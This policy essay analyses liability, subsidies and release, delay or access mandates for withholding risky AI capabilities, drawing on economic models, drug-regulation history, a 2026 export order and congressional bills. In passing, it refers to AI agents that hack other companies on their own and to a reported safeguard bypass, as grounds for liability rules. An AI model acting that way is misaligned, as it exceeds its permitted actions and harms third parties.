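California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from practices the state considers risky. Applied to a release, that remedy might not change the developer's decision either. Suppose a developer expects to earn $200 million from releasing a capability, with a 50% chance that it must surrender that profit. It still expects to keep $100 million, however large the harm. To make the developer withhold the capability, the remedy would also have to include something such as compensation for victims, surrender of profits from other products or costly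 changes to the business.

Florida's suit against OpenAI is more directly about misuse. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The complaint highlights the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. If a court held a developer liable for what a violent user did with its answers, other developers would have a direct reason to withhold more. The claims are still allegations. Also, most information that helps a gunman is far easier to find elsewhere than the expert help Anthropic withholds.

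The federal government prefers existing law to new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks take this view. Legal experts told her that cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak, and that few precedents show how careful a developer has to be or how courts would divide responsibility between the developer and the user. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, considers existing law inadequate and proposes three changes.

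As a result, no developer can estimate its borne share very confidently. A developer may put it near zero if it expects courts to blame the user, or above one if it fears a hostile jury after a deadly attack.

The SAFE AI Act is the main proposal in Congress that combines liability with broader safety rules. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in Transformer, reports that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This clearly covers an agent that hacks another company on its own, but it may not cover a model that gives a poisoner the help he asked for, which is the danger that biology restrictions are meant to prevent. That depends on whose intention counts, and the sponsors had not yet published the bill's full text.

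If the clause covers only a model's own misconduct, the borne share for misuse stays roughly the same. If it also covers misuse, its effect depends on whether developers can avoid liability by showing they took reasonable care. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as a floor that states could raise. A developer could therefore face a higher borne share in California than in Utah for the same release. Since a model sold online is hard to confine to one state, the strictest state's law might in practice determine what everyone can use.

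Other proposals would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*) or would impose criminal as well as civil liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). All of these measures target harm that AI systems cause rather than harm that results when a developer withholds one.

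### Harm caused by withholding

American tort law generally does not make a company pay for failing to help a stranger, even when helping would have been cheap. If a patient's treatment arrived six months late because a laboratory could not use Fable 5, she would have almost no chance of winning a lawsuit against Anthropic. She never dealt with the company, and she could not show that Fable 5 would have led to her drug sooner.

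A developer can be liable for withholding a capability only in narrow circumstances. A drug company could sue if the developer promised molecular design in a contract and then blocked it. Customers might claim deception if a developer secretly weakened its model's answers, as Anthropic first planned to do for some AI development work. Competition law occasionally requires a dominant company to deal with its rivals, but its purpose is to protect competition rather than patients.

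Thousands of patients sued Gilead Sciences for delaying an HIV drug that they said the company knew to be safer than a similar, older one it sold. In January 2024 a California appeals court allowed their negligence claim to proceed, and the state's Supreme Court then agreed to review that ruling. But those patients had taken the older drug and said it had injured them. A biologist who gets a worse answer from an Opus model has a much weaker claim, and the patients who might have benefited from her research have a weaker one still.

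So developers may have to pay for harm from a release, but they almost never pay outsiders for benefits lost through withholding. In principle, a law could correct this by making them pay for both. If w is the share of everyone else's losses that a developer has to cover, it withholds when

b × H > P + w × (C − P)

When b and w both equal one, this becomes H > C, which is the test for society as a whole. In the invented biology case, the developer would owe $1,380 million for a year of withholding, on top of its lost profit. In the coding case, everyone else gains $150 million from the restriction, so the developer would be entitled to that amount, most of it paid by its rivals.

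A law making developers liable for withholding capabilities would be nearly unworkable. The twenty drug projects in the biology case have a 36% chance of producing no therapy, and even if one would have succeeded, a court could not identify which patients would have benefited. The law would also give developers a new reason not to build useful capabilities, since a company that never trained a biology model could not be liable for withholding it.

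## When to use subsidies and when to use mandates

A developer that pays for all the harm it causes still withholds too much if it captures only a small share of the benefit. In principle, a government can correct this by paying for release. A payment of s raises the cost of withholding from P to P + s, so a fully liable developer withholds only when H exceeds P + s. Society gains from withholding when H exceeds C, and the two thresholds match when

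s = C − P

In the invented biology case, the payment for a year's release is $1,380 million. In the coding case, the developer should instead pay a charge of $150 million if it releases.

### Why no government could pay it

The right payment to a developer that bears a share b of the harm is b × C − P. A developer that bears 5% of the harm from the biology capability should pay $121 million to release it. If a government instead gave it $1,380 million, it would keep releasing until expected harm reached $31.6 billion, 20 times the level at which society would want it to stop.

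Even for a fully liable developer, the estimates of social cost are too rough.

| Invented case | Correct payment for release |
|---|---|
| Biology, as above | $1,380 million |
| Biology, if patients lose nothing | $380 million |
| Biology, if the restriction also makes drug projects less likely to succeed | $5,180 million |
| Coding, as above | −$150 million |
| Coding, if rivals earn no profit on the customers they gain | $20 million |

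In coding, the government cannot even be sure whether to pay the developer or charge it. In biology, if the government pays $5,180 million when the right figure is $1,380 million, the developer releases a capability with $3,000 million of expected harm. Society is then $1,420 million worse off than if the developer had withheld it. The developer knows more about its customers than the government does, and it gains by exaggerating what they would lose if the capability were withheld.

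Much of the money would also pay for releases that would happen without it. If the biology capability had an expected harm of only $100 million, the developer would release it for the $200 million profit alone. The payment itself is a transfer, but the taxes that fund it discourage some work and investment. If each dollar of tax costs the economy 20 cents, raising $1,380 million costs society $276 million.

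In the coding case, a government could pay the developer $150 million to withhold instead of charging it $150 million to release. Both policies have the same effect on a capability that already exists. But the charge makes dangerous capabilities less profitable to build, while the payment makes them more profitable. A company could spend $50 million on a capability it never meant to sell, then collect $150 million for withholding it. Similarly, *Perverse effects of carbon markets* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that chemical plants in Russia began producing far more waste gas when carbon markets rewarded them for destroying it.

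A company can also exaggerate the danger of what it has built. Guerreiro and colleagues derive a tax that corrects for disagreement between a developer and its regulator. Under this tax, an optimistic developer pays more than the expected harm to others and a pessimistic one pays less. Because the regulator cannot observe what the developer believes, every developer has a reason to act worried, and one that seemed worried enough would receive a subsidy.

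### Subsidies that need less information

A government can reduce the loss from a restriction by paying for specific measures, without estimating the whole of C. The most direct measure is checking users. A developer will pay for a check only if the profit from that customer covers it. If checking a two-person laboratory costs $5,000 and the laboratory would bring in $2,000 of profit, the developer turns it away. If the developer's captured share is 13%, as in the biology case, the laboratory's access is worth about $15,800 to society, so a public grant for the check would produce a net gain of about $10,800.

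Checks restore benefits without restoring much harm only if they keep attackers out. In the biology case, society recovers $790 million if laboratories that do half the blocked work get access. Blocking avoids $2,000 million of harm, so giving these laboratories access is worthwhile unless it brings back about 40% or more of that harm, through stolen accounts or dishonest employees. A government should pay the checker the same fee whether a laboratory passes or fails, since a checker paid only for approvals will approve too many. But money may not be the main obstacle. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program grew slowly partly because the company was working out with the US government whom to admit.

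Research credits pay part of a scientist's bill for computing or AI, which helps the scientist get better results from a substitute for the withheld model. If credits paid for longer runs or extra tools and halved the gap between the substitute and the withheld model, the hypothetical institute would recover $200,000 of its $400,000 annual loss. Harm hardly rises, because the dangerous capability stays blocked. But credits don't help with tasks that have no substitute, and when computing is scarce, they may only shift computing from one user to another.

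Credits may also fail if something other than computing holds users back. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, model two competing firms that use their own data to adapt a provider's AI. In their model, computing subsidies help consumers only when the costs of computing and preparing data are both fairly low. The provider and the firms can also profit from the subsidy. A laboratory differs from a firm selling an AI product, but it may also need money to clean its data before cheaper computing is much use.

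A government could also run the withheld model itself, on secure computers where approved scientists submit their work and staff watch for misuse. This would suit academic laboratories that are not profitable enough for a developer to serve. But it requires skills that few governments have, and a second copy of the model, which gives thieves another target. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2024 count in which industry alone had built 71 large AI models and governments had built two.

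Prizes pay only for results, so the government doesn't have to guess which project will succeed. A prize for a new medicine would come too late to affect a developer's decision this year, and it would go to a drug company rather than to the developer. A prize for a better filter is more promising. In the earlier example, the developer that bore 13% of the harm would lose about $23 million by buying the more precise filter, so a $25 million prize would be enough to change its decision. The judges would need a secret collection of realistic attacks to test each entry, and a filter that passed could still miss attacks disguised in a new way.

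*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares subsidies for safety work with fines for accidents. In the paper's model, one provider supplies AI to several competing firms, and both the provider and the firms can pay for extra training that makes accidents rarer. Competition generally pushes the firms to invest more than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it bargains over its fees and receives only part of the value its safety work creates. Fines and subsidies both increase investment, but fines reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI, while subsidies raise profits at public expense.

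Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful. The second assumption is reasonable for a filter that blocks fewer harmless questions, but not for withholding, which makes a model safer by making it less useful. The results therefore support subsidies for filters but provide little evidence about subsidies for release.

### Orders to withhold

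A mandate is a legal order to withhold, delay or provide access to a capability. A regulator needs to know only that H exceeds C to order a developer to withhold a capability, but must estimate the difference between C and P to set a payment. An order also works in the coding case, where even full liability is too weak to make the developer withhold.

When one developer withholds a coding capability, attackers and programmers can both switch to a rival. An order that covers every developer removes that option. In the earlier example of attacks with a coding model, restricting one company avoids $100 million of damage, while restricting all of them avoids $400 million. But the social cost can also be several times higher when programmers have no replacement, as it was for the imaginary biologist. The $50 million estimate for coding assumes that rivals keep selling, so it can't be used to judge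 an industry-wide order.

Guerreiro and colleagues favour testing and approval over taxes. In their model, a developer chooses how far to go beyond existing technology, and going further brings more uncertainty about harm. The regulator can require a trial with a small group of users before deciding on general release. This power matters most when uncertainty is moderate, because the developer would release immediately even though society would be better off testing first.

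For any given algorithm, this system leads to the right decisions about testing and release, but it doesn't correct the choice of what to build. The developer bears little of the harm, so it may attempt advances that are too risky. A regulator could threaten to reject anything too ambitious, but the threat isn't credible, because once a useful algorithm exists and has passed its trial, society gains from its release.

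Trials can also make more ambitious technology worthwhile. In one numerical example, an unregulated developer chooses an innovation level of 0.6. A planner acting for society chooses 0.16 if it has to release the technology to everyone at once, but 10.7 if it can test first. The units are arbitrary, and the trial reveals the harm perfectly.

Real trials would reveal much less about the risk that biology restrictions address. If one user in a million would try to start a pandemic, a trial with 10,000 laboratories would almost certainly miss such a user. Tests in which experts try to misuse the model would be more informative. A small trial is better suited to detecting harm that many ordinary users would notice, such as bad medical advice.

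### Orders to delay

A delay is most useful when the harm decreases over time. If maintainers need three months to repair the flaws a new model can find, restricting access for those three months can prevent almost as many attacks as a permanent restriction would. A developer may be unwilling to wait if a rival will take its customers, which is the usual argument for requiring all developers to wait.

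*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when such a race occurs. Two companies can each release an AI system now, or test it and release it later. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it isn't. The company that releases first keeps a larger share of the market.

Their formula gives the following results for an example with two companies and invented numbers. Each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and there is a 33% chance that both are safe. A safe system would earn its company 1 unit of profit in each period if it had the market to itself, and an unsafe one would cost it 1 unit in damages. Releasing without testing therefore loses 0.10 units on average in the first period. Testing finds every danger, and both periods count equally.

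| Share kept by the first company if both systems are safe | Expected later gain from releasing first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.13 | Both release untested |
| 70% | 0.07 | Each releases untested if it expects the other to |
| 60% | 0.03 | Both test first |

At 90%, the gain from going first exceeds the expected loss, so both companies rush, although both would earn more by waiting. At 70%, a company does better by rushing only if its rival rushes too, because the two then share the market and each expects to lose only 0.05. The companies could then keep a promise to wait if each believed the other.

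The opposite problem arises when tests are poor and the systems are very similar. A company can then learn whether its own system is safe by watching what happens to its rival's, so each waits for the other to go first. Both may hold back even when releasing would raise their combined profit. A publicly funded trial might help them, but a mandatory delay would not.

For a company without rivals, Choi and colleagues derive the same condition as the borne share rule. With rivals, they also want governments to reduce the advantage of releasing first, for example by supporting open-weight models and giving academics more computing and data. Where that isn't enough, they suggest direct regulation based on risk, such as the EU's AI Act. Their support for open weights is poorly suited to dangerous capabilities, because they model a company that can stop the harm by withdrawing its system. Nobody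 can withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

A badly designed mandatory delay can make products worse. Qi (2026), in the preliminary paper *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two companies whose systems become better and safer the longer they work on them. In the model, the law requires each company to announce that its system is finished and then wait to release it, without changing it in the meantime. Each company still wants to reach the market first, so it announces earlier. The systems come out on the same date as they would without the law, but the companies have done less work on them.

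The table shows one set of results, in arbitrary units.

| Policy | Release time | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory delay | 0.38 | −1.14 |
| No policy | 0.38 | −0.59 |
| Tax equal to the expected harm | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Voluntary commitments that companies keep | 2.40 | 0.70 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.71 |

With these settings, a delay of half the original development time lowers the quality of the released systems from 32% of the maximum to 17%. The standard does best because a company cannot meet it by announcing early. Voluntary commitments do almost as well in the model, but only if everyone can see a breach and the others punish it. Qi points out that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, when its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

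A delay backfires only if the company stops improving its system during the wait, competition is intense, and the advantage of being first depends on the announcement. A regulator can prevent the first of these conditions by letting developers keep working. Anthropic rewrote Fable 5's biology filter within about two months of launch, so a rule that froze filters during a review could do real damage.

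The paper's ranking also depends on its assumption that better systems are less harmful. For biology and hacking, a more capable model may be more dangerous, so a minimum standard of general quality would not protect anyone. The standard would have to set requirements for safeguards, such as the share of disguised attacks a filter must stop and the share of ordinary research it must let through.

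### Orders to provide access

A mandate to provide access suits a capability that is valuable to society, unprofitable for the developer and of little use to attackers. Answering questions about a neglected tropical disease may be an example, since the developer has little reason to improve a filter that blocks them by mistake. A regulator could require the developer to serve any laboratory that passed a public check, at the normal price.

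If the developer remained liable for misuse by customers it could not refuse, it would have good reason to obstruct the order. The law could protect the developer from that liability as long as it monitored accounts and reported suspicious requests. The public body that approved the laboratory would then be responsible for mistakes, which might make it too cautious.

Mandates to give laboratories access to a model are hard to enforce. A developer could appear to comply while giving slow service or weakened answers, and a biologist who has never seen the full model's answer would not know what was missing. To detect this, inspectors would have to run the same tasks on the model the laboratories get and the one the company uses itself.

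### Drug regulators and invisible losses

Regulators hear from the victims of dangerous products they approve, but seldom from the people who would have been helped by useful products they refuse. In 1974, Alexander Schmidt, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticize the agency for approving drugs and none for failing to approve one.

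A regulator that undercounts lost benefits can block too much even if it estimates harm correctly. Suppose it gives full weight to harm but counts only 13 cents of each dollar of lost benefit. It would block the hypothetical biology capability once expected harm passes about $200 million, the same threshold a fully liable developer would use. Replacing liability with this regulator would therefore not reduce excessive withholding.

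Drug approval provides the longest record of such losses. Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16. He used earlier market data to predict how many would have appeared without the law, then subtracted the money people saved by not buying useless drugs from the lost consumer surplus. The net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

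Later researchers questioned how much of the fall the law had caused. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was looser. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain. On that comparison, the stricter American rules roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, and something else caused the rest of the decline. *Reputation and Power* (Daniel Carpenter, 2010) shows that FDA officials were already asking for evidence of effectiveness in the 1950s, so 1962 is a poor dividing line.

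People also disagreed about which drugs had disappeared. FDA officials argued that the number of important new drugs had held steady, so the drugs patients lost were mostly minor variations on existing products. Peltzman's method cannot easily settle this because it infers a drug's value from what people buy, and doctors and patients may misjudge a drug that has not been properly tested.

Evidence from a later reform supports the view that delay can do great harm. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* that faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. The reform led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life, even if it was to blame for every death from drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew. This is a good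 precedent for paying a regulator to work faster, although drugs that reach a reviewer, unlike new AI capabilities, have already been through years of trials.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has used the regulation of drugs, cars and aircraft as a model for regulating AI. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, written by a biologist, objects that India and Turkey control medicines more loosely, yet their misuse is not a major cause of death there. This is weak evidence, because those countries use many drugs that stricter regulators have already examined. The second, better objection is that people remember the regulations that lasted and forget failures, such as the United States' classification of some cryptography as a munition.

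The post also describes a hypothetical law that forces every new model to copy Fable 5's original biology safeguards. Anthropic could correct those safeguards when users complained, but a law might have kept them in place for years.

### The June 2026 order

The US government showed in June 2026 how blunt an order can be. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's public launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

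Anthropic said officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards on some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, which summarized Anthropic's account, described the order as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) analyzed it, so outsiders could not judge how much harm it was meant to prevent.

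The Commerce Department ended the order on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), 18 days after it began. Nobody has a good estimate of what users lost, but the losses probably differed greatly between groups. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout, and Fable 5 was already sending it most of biologists' and chemists' questions, so they lost very little. Programmers lost the difference between Fable 5 and the best model they could still use. Few can have rebuilt their work around a model that was three days old, though some must have had to abandon projects halfway.

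Organizations that used Mythos 5 to search for software flaws probably lost the most per user. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so defenders who still had Mythos Preview could have used it instead. Foreign customers also learned that they could lose an American model overnight. If some of them chose a supplier with less capable models as a result, their loss lasted well beyond June.

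Anthropic lost some of the weeks when the new model would have sold best. Given the 12-week half-life for leading models, an 18-day delay reduces a version's sales by about 14% in a market of constant size, but customers who went back to Opus 4.8 would have made up part of that revenue.

The order applied only to foreigners, but it cut off Americans too, probably because Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality. A cost estimate based only on the order's text would have left out all the American users. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but few models could meet a standard that required every safeguard to be impossible to bypass.

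In an essay published shortly after the launch, Amodei said the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. But the June order came without any public assessment of that kind.

### Approval powers in Congress

As of early December 2026, none of the three major proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced AI is law. Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

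| Proposal | Sponsor | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | The government can block a model, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and the government can require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

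The MONITOR Act would make regulatory delays much more harmful. If officials have to approve every advanced model, a backlog keeps useful models from everyone, even though no official has decided they are dangerous. A backlog lets dangerous models through if officials instead have to act to block them. Requiring approval is therefore the better default where one mistake could kill millions of people, while a power to block is better where mistakes are smaller and easier to reverse.

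The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth could prevent harm that release rules would not, such as an accident during a company's own testing. They could also stop developers from building useful capabilities, and nobody can estimate the value of a medicine that might have come from a model that was never trained. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is longer than many models stay on the market.

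All three proposals would be safer with some protection against the kind of bias seen in drug regulation. Congress could require the regulator to publish an estimate of lost benefits with every refusal and to review each refusal after a few months, since rivals' models may have changed both costs by then. It could also fund someone to represent excluded users, such as patients and small laboratories.

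### Matching the instrument to the costs

| Cost pattern | Example | Instrument | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society loses far more than the developer, and general release would be dangerous | Molecular design | Public funding for user checks, and prizes for better filters | An attacker passes the check |
| Society loses far more than the developer, and release would do little harm | Questions about a neglected disease | An order to provide access, with protection from liability | The developer gives poor service |
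| The developer loses more than society, and avoided harm exceeds social cost | Coding with close rivals | An order to withhold, or a charge for release | Rivals sell the same capability to attackers |
| The developer loses more than society, and avoided harm is below social cost | Harmless everyday coding help | None, since the developer already wants to release | A regulator blocks it anyway |
| Harm falls quickly as defenders prepare | Finding software flaws | A short delay for all developers, with early access for defenders | Defenders without access stay exposed |
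| Possible damage exceeds what any developer could pay | Help with starting a pandemic | Approval before release, after expert tests | Officials ignore lost benefits |
| The developer may profit from the restriction | Help with building rival AI models | Public disclosure of the restriction and review by competition authorities, with no subsidy | Regulators cannot separate safety from self-interest |
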